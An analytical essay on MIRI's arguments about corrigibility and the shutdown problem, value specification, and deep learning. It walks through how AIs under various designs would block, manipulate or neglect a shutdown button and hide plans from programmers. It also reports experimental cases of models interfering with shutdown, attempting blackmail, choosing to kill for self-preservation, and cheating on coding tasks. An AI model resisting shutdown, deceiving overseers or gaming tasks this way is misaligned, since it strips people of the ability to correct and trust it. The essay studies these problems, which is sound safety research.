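$E$ stands for expected value. In the example, the bonus is $10 - 2 = 8$, so shutting down is now worth $2 + 8 = 10$, the same as carrying on. The AI no longer gains anything by blocking the button, and it gains nothing by getting someone to press it.

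But the AI also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose that maintaining the button lowers utility by 0.1, and that if it breaks, the AI will keep running after a press, which has a utility of −100 under $U_S$.

| First action | Value if nobody presses | $U_S$ if somebody presses | Bonus | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the button | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Let it break | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

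The AI lets the shutdown button break because the bonus grows to make up for any disaster that results. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds however little effort maintenance takes and however bad the consequences are. An AI that writes software for heavy machinery would spend no time making the machinery obey the button. Later analyses agree that indifference methods remove the AI's incentive to control the shutdown instruction but give it no reason to preserve equipment it needs only for shutting down.

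The formula has a second flaw. Until the AI finds out whether the button has been pressed, it behaves as though nobody will press it. Imagine a fair coin toss that is worth 10 to the AI if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. Suppose the AI can also build a small arm that will press the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the AI values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. An AI that can't reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing damage whenever it gets bad news, so that people will press the button for it.

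Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment, describes several people's attempts to repair the idea. One was to give the two goals fixed weights, for example 75 percent for the normal goal and 25 percent for shutting down, however likely the button was to be pressed. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, such an AI would commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hit. It would then treat the chance of an impact as 25 percent, as if the button could change the asteroid's path.

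Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered making the weight match the real probability of a press, given what the AI decides to do. In the simple version, the AI may never settle on a decision. Suppose the asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting. If the AI gives a press a weight of 1 percent, it prefers to press the button only if the asteroid hits, which makes a press 99 percent likely. If it gives a press a weight of 99 percent, it prefers to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes a press 1 percent likely. Their actual proposal cut the causal link between the asteroid and the button inside the AI's calculation. Arbital's contributors suspected that the AI would then treat the real world, where the two are linked, as nearly impossible.

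Armstrong and Laurent Orseau had more success with a narrower problem, showing that some standard learning programs do not learn to avoid interruptions. One of these, a Q-learner, rates each situation by the best action it could take next. Interrupting it does not change the rating, which is calculated as if the program will always be free to take that action. These programs accept interruptions because they cannot represent them, and Arbital's contributors did not expect a general AI to have the same limitation. Some journalists nonetheless reported that the off-switch problem had been solved.

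### Fully updated deference

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a different reason for an AI to accept correction. The AI would try to satisfy people's preferences, but it would be uncertain what these were and would have to learn them from what people do. Someone reaching for the switch would be evidence that the AI is about to do something they don't want.

Suppose an AI could build a road. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that people want the road, which would make it worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that they don't, which would make it worth −10. Building the road without giving anyone a chance to object is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. Leaving its off switch alone is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ if people use the switch exactly when they don't want the road, so the AI leaves it alone.

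Then the AI studies people until it is 99 percent sure that they want the road. Building the road without letting them stop it is now worth $9.9 - 0.1 = 9.8$. Suppose that in 5 percent of cases, people would mistakenly stop a road they wanted. Leaving them in control is then worth $0.99 \times 0.95 \times 10 \approx 9.4$, so the AI disables the switch. Once the AI has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them, which Yudkowsky called the problem of fully updated deference.

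A defender of Russell can reply that an AI that really knows what people want should sometimes overrule a mistaken press of the off switch. This is reasonable if the AI's method of learning about people is sound. But if the designers got that method wrong, the AI may be 99 percent sure of something false, which is when people most need the switch.

Soares and colleagues had already made this objection to uncertainty about utility functions in general. They imagined an AI that must maximise everyone's internal satisfaction and has to find out what produces it. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

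A commenter on the Arbital article was less worried. If people could solve the rest of AI control, the commenter thought, the shutdown problem would probably be solved by either a principled treatment of uncertainty about values or an AI that adopted its users' preferences about shutdown. On this view, utility indifference treats a symptom. The commenter thought the natural motive for studying corrigibility was the idea that it should follow from some kind of intellectual humility. Soares and colleagues had wanted something similar, an AI that in some deep sense understood that it might be flawed, but they said they were not even close to formalising one.

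### "Anti-natural"

In the September 2021 chat about AGI interventions, Yudkowsky told an anonymous participant that corrigibility was "anti-natural", and that this was the hardest part of the alignment problem to explain. He meant that it was incredibly hard to find a coherent way of planning that makes an AI willing to let people shut it off without also giving it a reason to manipulate them into doing so. These two requirements are the second and third conditions in the 2015 paper.

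Yudkowsky doubted that he could get the point across by stating it. On 8 September he told Ngo that the only way to make someone understand it might be to have them try to design an agent with a working shutdown button, show them how each attempt fails, and then go through the problem with Russell's proposal. With luck, he thought, they would start to see why corrigibility is "contrary to the structure of things that are good at optimization."

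But Yudkowsky had found that people avoided the lesson. The exercise requires them to work with expected utilities, and when their designs fail, they say they'll build an agent that is good at getting results without the explicit utilities that caused the trouble. He thought they had missed that any capable agent gets its results through certain structures, whether or not anyone has written down a utility function.

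Soares illustrated this without the mathematics. He had already compared a plan that works under many different conditions to a laser. In his notes of 12 September, he added that to hit a small, distant target, the laser must refocus when it meets fog and change direction when it meets a mirror. Shutting an AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goals is like putting up a mirror. People want a plan that corrects for every kind of interference except theirs, which Soares thought was a very unnatural thing to ask for.

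Yudkowsky called it a good analogy. He added that corrigibility was "moderately strongly contrary" to being a powerful planner, rather than simply a separate feature that such a planner might or might not have. As evidence, he described a workshop where a roomful of people spent several days inventing ever more complicated systems meant to let someone shut them down, all of which failed. He said people outside MIRI sometimes published supposed solutions that MIRI had already considered and dismissed because they would not work for powerful agents.

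The laser comparison explains why the difficulty might go beyond one formula, but it assumes that the target stays the same whatever people do. A surgeon who works around every complication will still stop if the patient withdraws consent, because she was never aiming to finish the operation at any cost. An AI might likewise aim to do whatever its operators currently want. But this leads to a similar problem, because an AI that aims to carry out instructions can make its job easier by getting people to give it easy ones. Surgeons could also talk patients into simple operations, and although most don't, nobody can write down what stops them.

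### Whether obedience can be trained

Ngo had made a similar suggestion on 5 September. He thought a mind could just as plausibly have a rough goal of something like obedience as a goal of making paperclips. If people trained an AI on a lot of data that roughly rewarded obedience, he expected obedience to constrain it about as strongly as the survival instinct constrains humans. People do many things that conflict with that instinct, but he thought a constraint that strong would be a pretty good starting point.

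Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant an instinct for obedience as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness explicitly. People have no such instinct, although natural selection favoured fitness throughout their history. Ngo replied that it was unsurprising that our ancestors did not evolve to aim at genetic fitness, because they could not have understood the concept. He thought an AI trained on human language could presumably understand obedience. Yudkowsky answered that optimising hard for one thing tends to produce other things that went along with it in training, and that this problem applies to any goal.

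Yudkowsky also thought obedience would be much harder to train than paperclip-making, even if people could instil simple goals perfectly. When Ngo asked why, he gave his argument that rulebooks are unwieldy. They agreed they might discuss the comparison next time, but at that meeting Ngo suggested starting with another topic, and they did not return to it that day.

The rulebook argument works against an AI with a separate rule for every situation. It is less convincing against an obedient AI, because "do what the operator asks" is a single short rule, and the AI can use its general intelligence to work out the details. The harder question is whether a goal learned from easy cases will still hold as the AI becomes more capable.

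Yudkowsky had discussed this in the chat about AGI interventions. He imagined training a young AI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in some special contexts and then making it far more powerful without further training. He thought it would probably realise that the answer was 4, because the general methods that made it good at arithmetic would extend further than the exception. Similarly, he expected that an AI trained not to manipulate people would find forms of manipulation the training had never covered as it got better at modelling people and planning.

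An anonymous participant objected that an AI useful enough to solve complex problems would need more than superficial fixes. The participant argued that people would notice serious faults at simpler levels, and thought it very unlikely that an AI which appeared to follow human values would suddenly stop at some higher level. Yudkowsky replied that a very intelligent AI would also have a reason to hide what it was doing.

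The arithmetic example may make obedience seem harder to preserve than it is. An AI that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will make mistakes when it counts things, so nearly everything it learns will push it towards the right answer. But an AI can let people switch it off without being wrong about the world, so ordinary learning might never remove its obedience. Training it to reach difficult goals could do so if obedience got in the way.

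### What the failed designs show

Yudkowsky's claim in 2021 covered powerful planners in general, including any that people might train. Most of the evidence he mentioned came from attempts to design agents on paper.

Each repair left the AI either with some use for the button or with no reason to care about it. This pattern makes bad luck a less likely explanation for the failures, but few people had tried. If a solution exists and each serious attempt has a one-in-ten chance of finding it, ten independent attempts will all fail with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so ten failures would be weak evidence that no solution exists. The actual attempts resembled each other, which makes them less informative than independent ones. Yudkowsky's account of the workshop also doesn't give outsiders enough detail to examine the designs.

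The designs also had to meet a very demanding standard, because Soares and colleagues assumed an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Even a tiny incentive decides what such an agent does. In the maintenance example, an advantage of 0.1 was enough. A trained network has no separate $U_N$ to combine with $U_S$, and it may keep a habit that slightly reduces its score, so the theorem about maintenance doesn't apply to it directly. Yudkowsky could answer that training on increasingly hard tasks will gradually remove such habits, but the failed designs do little to support that prediction.

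Current AI models usually let people stop them, but in some experiments a few have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Yudkowsky was talking about much more capable planners, so neither result settles the argument.

### Formal proposals since 2021

Researchers have continued to work on the formal problem. Thornley, the philosopher who disputed the coherence theorems, proved results that partly support MIRI's pessimism. He showed that, under assumptions that seem innocuous, agents will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. He used these results to identify which assumptions a designer should drop.

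Thornley himself chose to drop complete preferences. His agent has preferences between two futures in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between futures in which it shuts down at different times. Suppose an agent can earn 4 if someone shuts it down at noon or 10 if it runs until evening, and the two are equally likely. Blocking the shutdown button reduces its earnings by 1 and guarantees that it runs until evening. An ordinary maximiser expects $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$ without blocking and $10 - 1 = 9$ with it, so it blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes with the same shutdown time. Blocking would leave it with 3 instead of 4 if it still stopped at noon, and with 9 instead of 10 if it ran until evening. Since blocking is worse in both cases, the agent does not block the button.

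Thornley does more than refuse Yudkowsky's exercise, because he states exactly what replaces expected utility and why the agent can still be competent. But his agent won't give up 0.1 to repair a broken button either, since that also leaves it worse off at noon and in the evening. Designers would have to give it some other reason to make the repair. A capable agent might also fill the gaps in its preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell's argument about bargaining suggests, and then start to resist being switched off. Thornley and several colleagues have trained small agents in simple grid worlds to vary how long they run while still collecting rewards, which suggests that training can produce something like the intended preferences on a small scale.

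Another proposal is for an AI to maximise the satisfaction of its present and future utility functions together, so that it has less reason to resist a change of goals. Such an AI might prefer to acquire a goal that is very easy to satisfy, so the proposal includes a penalty for making goals easier or for the effort spent on doing so.

By 2026, some designs also kept safety separate from performance and ranked it higher. If the best possible performance earns 10 points and disobeying a stop command loses 11, no gain in performance can make up for disobedience. For some designs, this ranking provably holds even when the AI's estimates are slightly wrong. The AI still needs a correct test of what counts as obedience, and Soares and colleagues expected penalties to fail on this requirement. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will remain safe after someone has tampered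 with it, though people can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

None of these proposals meets all five conditions for a powerful AI trained by existing methods, but they show that a designer can drop part of the expected-utility framework and still reason precisely.

### From an open problem to a general obstacle

In 2015, Soares and colleagues called the shutdown problem "wide-open". They suspected that no simple combination of the two utility functions would work, and said further solutions might involve abandoning utility maximisation altogether. They thought it quite likely that the eventual framework for describing corrigible reasoning would look nothing like theirs.

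In 2021, Yudkowsky thought that abandoning expected utility missed the point. He now had a general explanation for why the designs had failed, which was that accepting correction conflicts with what makes a planner effective. The 2015 paper already argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction, but it did not conclude that designers would face the same problem in whatever framework they tried next.

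Yudkowsky thought that finding a method for corrigibility before competitors caught up was close to hopeless, but he did not say that corrigibility was impossible. In the chat about AGI interventions, he allowed that there could in principle be a superintelligent AI that engineered proteins and was corrigible enough not to want to improve itself further. He also corrected Ngo's summaries when they changed "by default" to "necessarily".

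The verdict is *same claim* on whether a capable AI will resist correction by default, and *changed claim* on the prospects for a solution. The problem was first presented as unsolved, and later as hard to solve because of the nature of capable planning. MIRI's published failed attempts at a solution support fairly well the claim that ideal agents resist correction by default. To support the stronger claim that every effective planner does so, Yudkowsky and Soares gave Ngo mainly the laser comparison and an exercise that Yudkowsky himself said rarely convinced anyone.

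## From specifying human values to getting an AI to pursue them

An off switch would matter less if an AI already wanted what people want. But giving an AI human values involves several problems, and people who argue about MIRI's record often have different ones in mind.

Specification, understanding and pursuit are separate problems. Specification means having a rule or procedure, in a form people can read and use, that ranks outcomes roughly as they would. Understanding means the AI has an accurate picture of what people value, and pursuit means it acts on those values. A con man understands what his victim values but doesn't pursue it. A grandson may want his grandmother to be happy but be unable to write down what that involves.

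### What MIRI treated as hard before 2018

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein separated the question of how to create an agent that will "reliably pursue the goals it is given" from the question of how to "formally specify beneficial goals". They thought the first question gave researchers more to work on at the time.

Soares (2015) argued in *The Value Learning Problem* that nobody could specify human values by hand. One of his examples was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then build an AI to produce as much of it as possible. Soares expected such an AI to make enormous numbers of cheap dolls that set off the recogniser.

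Suppose the AI has 70,000 kilograms of material, and its score is the number of happy-looking figures. If each figure weighs $m$ kilograms, it can make

$$N = \frac{70{,}000}{m}.$$

That is 1,000 figures the weight of an adult, or 70 million dolls weighing one gram each. The score doesn't depend on size or moral worth, so the AI lets both fall as far as they can. If the programmers forbid dolls, it drugs people, and if they forbid drugs, it stimulates the pleasure centres of people's brains. Soares objected to such patches, as he did to penalties for blocking a shutdown button, because the AI would keep looking for a way round them. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

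Soares wanted the AI to learn values from examples instead, as engineers train a program to recognise cats in a video when nobody can write a rule for it. He warned that examples can mislead, and retold an old story about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden among trees. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny day, so the program had learned to measure brightness. Someone who trains an AI on examples of happy people might also not think to include a smiling doll labelled as worthless. The AI could ask about anything the examples leave open, but it might spend a week on unimportant questions, such as ones about wind patterns, before it asked whether people need brains.

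Soares expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to understand people. He thought its model of them might already contain the answer about brains, and that the difficulty was designing the AI to use this knowledge correctly. He also wrote that working out what its designers intended would not make an AI do it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but use contraceptives anyway.

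Yudkowsky made the same distinction in his 2016 talk at Stanford, in a story about programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making the people around it happy. When it becomes more capable, it proposes giving them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for drugs. It then plans to alter people's brains to make them produce their own opiates. It now understands the programmers well enough to know they would object, so it hides the plan. The programmers are pleased to see it getting so many moral problems right. They have specified the wrong goal, and the AI's understanding of what they want only helps it to deceive them.

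In the machine-learning agenda of the same year, Taylor and her co-authors divided the work between specifying better objective functions and limiting the damage from imperfect ones. Soares told an audience at Google in 2017 that the critical work was mostly in designing a good way for an AI to learn values and in ensuring that its search for actions was "correctly hooked up" to what it had learned. He therefore treated both specifying values and getting an AI to pursue them as hard.

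MIRI's defenders did not always make these distinctions clearly. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) criticised an earlier paper on machine ethics for treating two claims as one. The first was that an AI can do great harm just by not caring about some of the things people care about. The second was that people may fail to make an AI care in the right way even if they take strong precautions. Sotala thought the paper defended the first claim reasonably well, but that evidence for it doesn't establish the second.

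### Natural selection and the goals of trained systems

In 2015, Soares used evolution to show that a creature can know what it was selected for and still not want it. In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky used evolution to predict what training would produce. He based his reply to Ngo about obedience on this analogy, arguing that training tends to instil things that correlated with its target rather than the target itself.

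Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of an organism's genes. Among our ancestors, people who enjoyed sex and sweet food tended to leave more copies, so those desires spread, but a desire to maximise the number of copies did not. The difference had little effect until people could make contraceptives and artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the old desires without helping anyone reproduce. Yudkowsky expected something similar from gradient descent. If two motives lead to the same outputs in training, the loss is the same for both.

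This makes a correct specification less useful than it was in the older picture, where programmers could write a goal directly into an AI and the right formula would solve most of the problem. If an AI acquires its goals through training, programmers could score its behaviour perfectly and still get an AI that pursues a different goal. In "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that training on an exact loss function doesn't give the AI that function as its goal.

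In the same list, he explained why he expected abilities to carry over to new situations better than goals. Training corrects false beliefs, so beliefs about the world tend towards a single answer, but many goals are compatible with good behaviour in the situations that training covers. He also thought a mismatch between an AI's goals and the intended ones could show up late. By his rough count, people had been gaining abilities for about 40,000 years when farming began, and their desires still served reproduction well enough. Contraception came much later, during a fast burst of technological progress. On this view, a long record of good behaviour from weaker AI would be poor evidence of how stronger AI would behave.

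Ngo had reservations about the comparison. He pointed out in his first log with Yudkowsky, on 5 September 2021, that a genome is too small to pass on what the parents know, so every child has to learn about the world again. He thought this had made people more inclined to pursue goals than AI needs to be. He also suggested that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, like taking over a tribe. Yudkowsky accepted the point about the genome but denied that this resemblance was the only reason.

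Ngo's point that our ancestors could not have understood genetic fitness seems more damaging to the analogy. A network trained on human writing has some concept of helpfulness before anyone trains it to be helpful.

Evolution is also a single case. Suppose someone has no idea how often an optimiser's target fails to become the goal of the intelligence it produces, and treats every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Seeing one failure raises their estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. That justifies concern but not near-certainty, and the calculation assumes that gradient descent and natural selection are the same kind of process. Yudkowsky replied to this sort of doubt in "AGI Ruin" by stressing that evolution is the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence.

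He used another biological comparison to argue against raising an AI like a child. In a chat with the blogger Scott Alexander, which MIRI published as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, he noted that some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather. The instructions for growing fur are in the animal, so a different species exposed to the same cold may not grow any. Likewise, a kind upbringing could fail to give an AI a conscience if the AI lacks whatever a child brings to it. The comparison is less convincing for an AI trained on text, because books contain far more information about human motives than cold weather does about how to grow fur.

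### Barnett's challenge

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could discuss ethical questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic:

1. They had said it would be hard to produce a usable function that tells people how good an outcome is.
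2. People could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's.
3. So this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had suggested.

Barnett distinguished an AI that merely understands human values, and might lie about them or stay silent, from one that gives people an answer they can use. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about people. He also did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values, and he warned against that reading at the top of his post.

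In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of human wishes because it increases how much people have to get into the AI's preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the machine if anyone could build it, but they are no reason to expect success.

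Bensinger said that MIRI had denied for more than 15 years that its argument depended on AI being bad at language. Soares only partly understood why GPT-4's answers to ethical questions should matter, unless someone had doubted that AI would understand ethics. Barnett complained that Yudkowsky had answered a claim Barnett had not made, which was largely true of Yudkowsky's first reply. But Yudkowsky had also given a reason why Barnett's actual claim might not matter much, which was that having a usable description of human values doesn't make an AI want to pursue them.

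### What the disputed texts allow

Barnett relied partly on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", in which someone uses a wish-granting machine to get their mother away from a burning building, and an explosion throws her out. Yudkowsky argued that a safe wish would have to include all the judgements the wisher would make about possible outcomes. Barnett took this to mean that the problem was extracting those judgements from a person's brain. That reading fits the text, but we can't conclude from the story that an intelligent AI would fail to understand the wish, because the machine in it has no intelligence. Bensinger added that a machine able to hold a good conversation would still need the right goals.

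The same dispute arose over Bensinger's own essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". MIRI's defenders cite it to show that the problem was always getting an AI to care. Barnett pointed out that Bensinger's AI does care about the goal its programmers wrote. It pursues that goal exactly but doesn't care what they meant. Bensinger argued that the programmers have to write the goal before the AI is intelligent enough to work out their meaning, and that it will have no reason to change the goal later. Barnett read this correctly, and Bensinger does treat specification as a real obstacle in the essay. He also says plainly that the finished AI would understand human values.

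Both sides can also cite the same page of MIRI's agenda. The 2017 edition, as Barnett quotes it, supports Yudkowsky and Bensinger by warning, alongside the contraception example, that an AI which works out its intended goals may not pursue them. The next paragraph supports Barnett by describing it as implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in a machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. By then, Soares and Fallenstein had renamed their section on values from "The Value Learning Problem" to "Value Specification".

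These texts show that MIRI did not expect a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and that MIRI had seen at least one difficulty besides making it care.

It is less clear that GPT-4 provided the function MIRI had wanted. Suppose it misjudges one plan in a million, each time by giving a terrible plan an excellent rating. Someone who asks about ten plans will almost certainly see no mistakes. An AI that searches ten million plans for the highest rating will come across about ten of these misjudged plans, and it will pick one if it scores better than every good plan. Soares had described this danger in 2015, warning that the best-scoring option might be one that no designer had imagined.

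Barnett thought that demanding more than human-level moral judgement was unreasonable and inconsistent with MIRI's earlier essays. That is a fair reading of the 2007 essay, which is about one person's own judgements, but not of the 2015 paper, where Soares wanted a goal that would stay safe when a superintelligence searched hard for ways to satisfy it.

Barnett had a stronger point about timing. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language this well so early. In a later review of Barnett's post, one reader recalled that people in 2007 knew a superintelligence could work out human values, but expected it to kill them before they could use the answer. GPT-4 could give an approximate answer while it was still too weak to kill people, and this changed the problem regardless of what MIRI had said about superintelligence.

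Yudkowsky conceded that the possibility of language models becoming central to advanced AI was a small reason for optimism, because people might be able to make readable sentences an essential part of the AI's thinking. But he didn't want to put a model's predictions of what people say about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He preferred to give it goals such as accepting correction and having little impact, but he thought the model's training text lacked these goals because people don't have those values. Another commenter replied that people do write about such ideas, so a model can learn the concepts and engineers could use them to define a goal.

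### From a description to a motive

One participant summed up Barnett's hope as a short piece of code that tells an AI to ask GPT what is good. A defender of MIRI answered that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and that nobody thinks this solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slower than the AI and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model's knowledge of human values could be part of the AI's own thinking.

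Better knowledge of values may still not make the right goal more likely. Another commenter argued that what matters is how hard it is for training to find the right goal compared with the wrong ones. Suppose training favours goals that take fewer bits to pick out from what the AI already knows, and gives a goal of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. If human values take 20 bits and "whatever the trainers approve of" takes 15, the wrong goal has a weight

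$$\frac{2^{-15}}{2^{-20}} = 2^5 = 32$$

times as large. If a better understanding of the world saves 10 bits on each, the lengths become 10 and 5, and the ratio is still 32. Nobody knows the real lengths, or whether gradient descent works much like this. But the example shows why an AI could find human values very easy to describe without becoming more likely to adopt them.

One critic questioned Yudkowsky's claim that training corrects beliefs better than goals, because trainers can penalise bad behaviour as well as bad predictions. If half the examples test behaviour, a bad preference would lower the score as much as a false belief. The reply was that trainers cannot penalise a motive that makes no difference to behaviour. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and believes that pleasing its trainers is the best way to do so for now, would get the same score as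 an AI that wants to help them. This shows that good scores don't guarantee good motives, but not that training is likely to find such a roundabout motive when a simple one would score just as well.

A year later Barnett said his wording had been careless, and restated his point in terms of behaviour. He recalled that around 2015 many people who wrote about AI safety imagined that designers would give an AI a goal and it would follow that goal to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually do what their users mean instead. This is a better argument than the one about understanding, because it concerns what the models do, but it doesn't show whether they would keep doing it if they were much more capable. One commenter who shared MIRI's worry accepted that language models already cared about people's preferences, and doubted only that this would survive much stronger optimisation. He said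 he would change his mind somewhat if users could no longer trick models out of their safety training, even without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

Readers have had the same argument about MIRI's other forecasts. In a discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), one participant said that if they had relied on their understanding of MIRI's writing about the speed of AI progress, they would have made bad predictions, whatever its writers meant. That is a reasonable complaint about the clarity of MIRI's writing, but it doesn't settle what MIRI claimed.

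### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They relied heavily on the evolution analogy and argued that training an AI to be helpful would give it strange preferences that overlap with helpfulness only in familiar situations. An AI powerful enough to create other situations would then, they argued, do things nobody wanted. Their argument does not depend on the AI misunderstanding people.

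*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions the premise that such an AI's motives would be alien, because developers first train current models on vast amounts of human writing. Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting people and sharing their motives only partly answers this objection. An actor can learn to imitate a murderer without wanting to kill anyone, but if an AI builds its motives from concepts it already has, and most of those are human, its motives may be much less strange than the ones evolution produced.

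Other critics called the book's central thesis unfalsifiable. They thought the book came closest to an empirical argument in its online supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares listed six lines of evidence that AI systems steer in alien directions. Their examples included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, several models in an invented scenario choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on programming tasks. These cases show that developers don't reliably get the behaviour they intend. They are weaker evidence of alien motives, because people also blackmail and cheat, and a model could have learned both from human writing.

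### How the argument changed

MIRI's researchers made the same claim about AI's understanding of human values from the 2015 paper to the replies to Barnett. They expected a sufficiently advanced AI to know what people value, but did not think this would make it safe.

The verdict on specification is also *same claim*, although Yudkowsky had come to rely on it less. In "AGI Ruin" he wrote that humanity's real values were too complicated to write down by hand and also too complicated to teach an AI on the first try. He no longer needed a full account of them, because he was asking only for an AI that could do one powerful task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares had already recommended starting with limited goals in 2017.

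The conclusion about getting an AI to pursue human values stayed the same, but the reason for it changed. Soares wrote in 2015 that designers must deliberately build an AI to act on what it knows about human values. By 2021 Yudkowsky was arguing, mainly from the analogy with evolution, that gradient descent gives them no reliable way to do so.

MIRI's account of which problem was hardest changed. In 2017, Soares described the critical work as mostly designing a good way to learn values and connecting the AI's search to the result. He later wrote that he had long seen most of the alignment problem as "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than working out what to point it at. Barnett was right that the 2017 view gave specification a larger share of the difficulty, but GPT-4's sensible answers don't show that people can turn a specification into an AI's motive.

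## What MIRI expected of deep learning

Yudkowsky's argument about motives assumes that powerful AI will come from gradient descent or something like it. MIRI's early texts did not assume this. Its researchers started with no particular view of how advanced AI would work and later came to expect large trained networks that nobody could interpret. Yudkowsky made some forecasts along the way that people can now check.

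### From any design to opaque networks

Even so, the 2014 agenda is more useful for an AI that pursues a definite goal and designs its own successors than for a system that does neither.

Taylor and her co-authors built the 2016 agenda around machine learning, and several of its eight topics concern the limits of training. One is informed oversight. Suppose an AI summarises a legal file of 10,000 pages, and a lawyer who has read 200 of them scores the summary. If the AI leaves out an inconvenient letter on page 6,000, the lawyer may still give it full marks, and training strengthens whatever made it leave the letter out. Other topics include how a system could notice that its examples don't settle a new case, how it could do a job well enough without doing it as thoroughly as possible, and how to measure its side effects.

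Engineers who later trained language models ran into problems much like these. But progress on the agenda was slow, and Taylor stopped working on it and left MIRI in 2017. The questions were hard to study at the time because they concerned trained systems far more capable than any that existed, which researchers could not experiment on and had no good mathematical model of.

In his 2018 update, Soares treated the opacity of neural networks as something to avoid. One of the new research directions was to look for foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start and could replace gradient descent. This was part of the work that MIRI stopped pursuing as its main effort in December 2020.

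In 2021 Yudkowsky was still complaining about "giant inscrutable vectors of floating-point numbers", but he had no replacement to suggest. MIRI was making the same claim about opacity as before, though it no longer had a plan for avoiding the problem.

### Surprise and vindication

In the September 2021 chat about AGI interventions, an anonymous participant asked how likely a sudden takeoff was. Yudkowsky answered by recalling his 2008 debate with Hanson. As he remembered it, Hanson had thought an AI would need separate training in many areas. Yudkowsky had expected methods that carry over from one area to another, since people can design cars without having evolved a part of the brain for it. But he had also thought general ability would require a complicated architecture. OpenAI then built GPT-3 with a fairly simple architecture, and it was more general than he had argued such systems would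 be. He said it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity was needed, and how fast these systems improved with more computing power.

Yudkowsky liked to say that, in his debate with Hanson, reality had turned out further to his side than he was himself. That description makes a mistake sound like a success. If Hanson guesses that a parcel weighs 10 kilograms, Yudkowsky guesses 5, and it weighs 1, then Yudkowsky was closer but still out by a factor of five. He admitted the mistake to Christiano on 14 September, calling it "a case of me being wrong".

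Yudkowsky claimed more credit for protein folding. He had said by 2008 that a superintelligence would be able to solve it, and some people had asked how he could know that. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 then solved it, though it was nowhere near a superintelligence. His forecast was correct but, as he acknowledged, he had not predicted how capable a system would need to be. Nobody could therefore have used his forecast to tell that a specialised network would solve the problem by 2020.

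The surprise about architecture also led Yudkowsky to stop thinking that AI had to rewrite itself to gain abilities quickly. He thought it might even stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, though he was not sure this would help anyone. He still expected an AI significantly smarter than people in every respect to improve itself rapidly, and suspected that he would do the same if he could copy and edit his own mind. A participant replied that existing learning algorithms might already be close to the best possible, which would leave such an AI little to gain. The verdict on whether AI needs to rewrite itself to become dangerous is *changed claim*, and Yudkowsky openly acknowledged the change.

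### "Stack More Layers"

Yudkowsky still doubted that enlarging GPT-3, which he called "Stack More Layers", would be enough to produce AGI. In the chat about interventions, one participant said that GPT would not kill everyone however far people scaled it up. Yudkowsky replied that MuZero and its predecessor AlphaZero scaled with more computing power and GPT-3 did not, so he expected AGI to look more like MuZero. He probably meant computing power at the time of use, since otherwise the reply would seem to contradict what he had just said about simple systems scaling fast. A larger GPT-3 is better than a smaller one, but a trained GPT-3 does a fixed amount of calculation for each fragment of text. MuZero can examine 50 or 5,000 possible futures before a move in Go, and it generally plays better when it examines more.

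The difference matters for safety because, if an AI improves whenever it gets more computing power, a thief with a large data centre can make it more dangerous without doing any research. Yudkowsky pictured the world ending in roughly this way, with several governments and companies holding copies of an AI that they could make more capable by adding computing power.

Ngo agreed that GPT-3 supported Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. But Ngo took GPT-3's weak pursuit of goals as evidence that capable AI could do without goals, while Yudkowsky took it as a sign that a different kind of system would reach AGI first.

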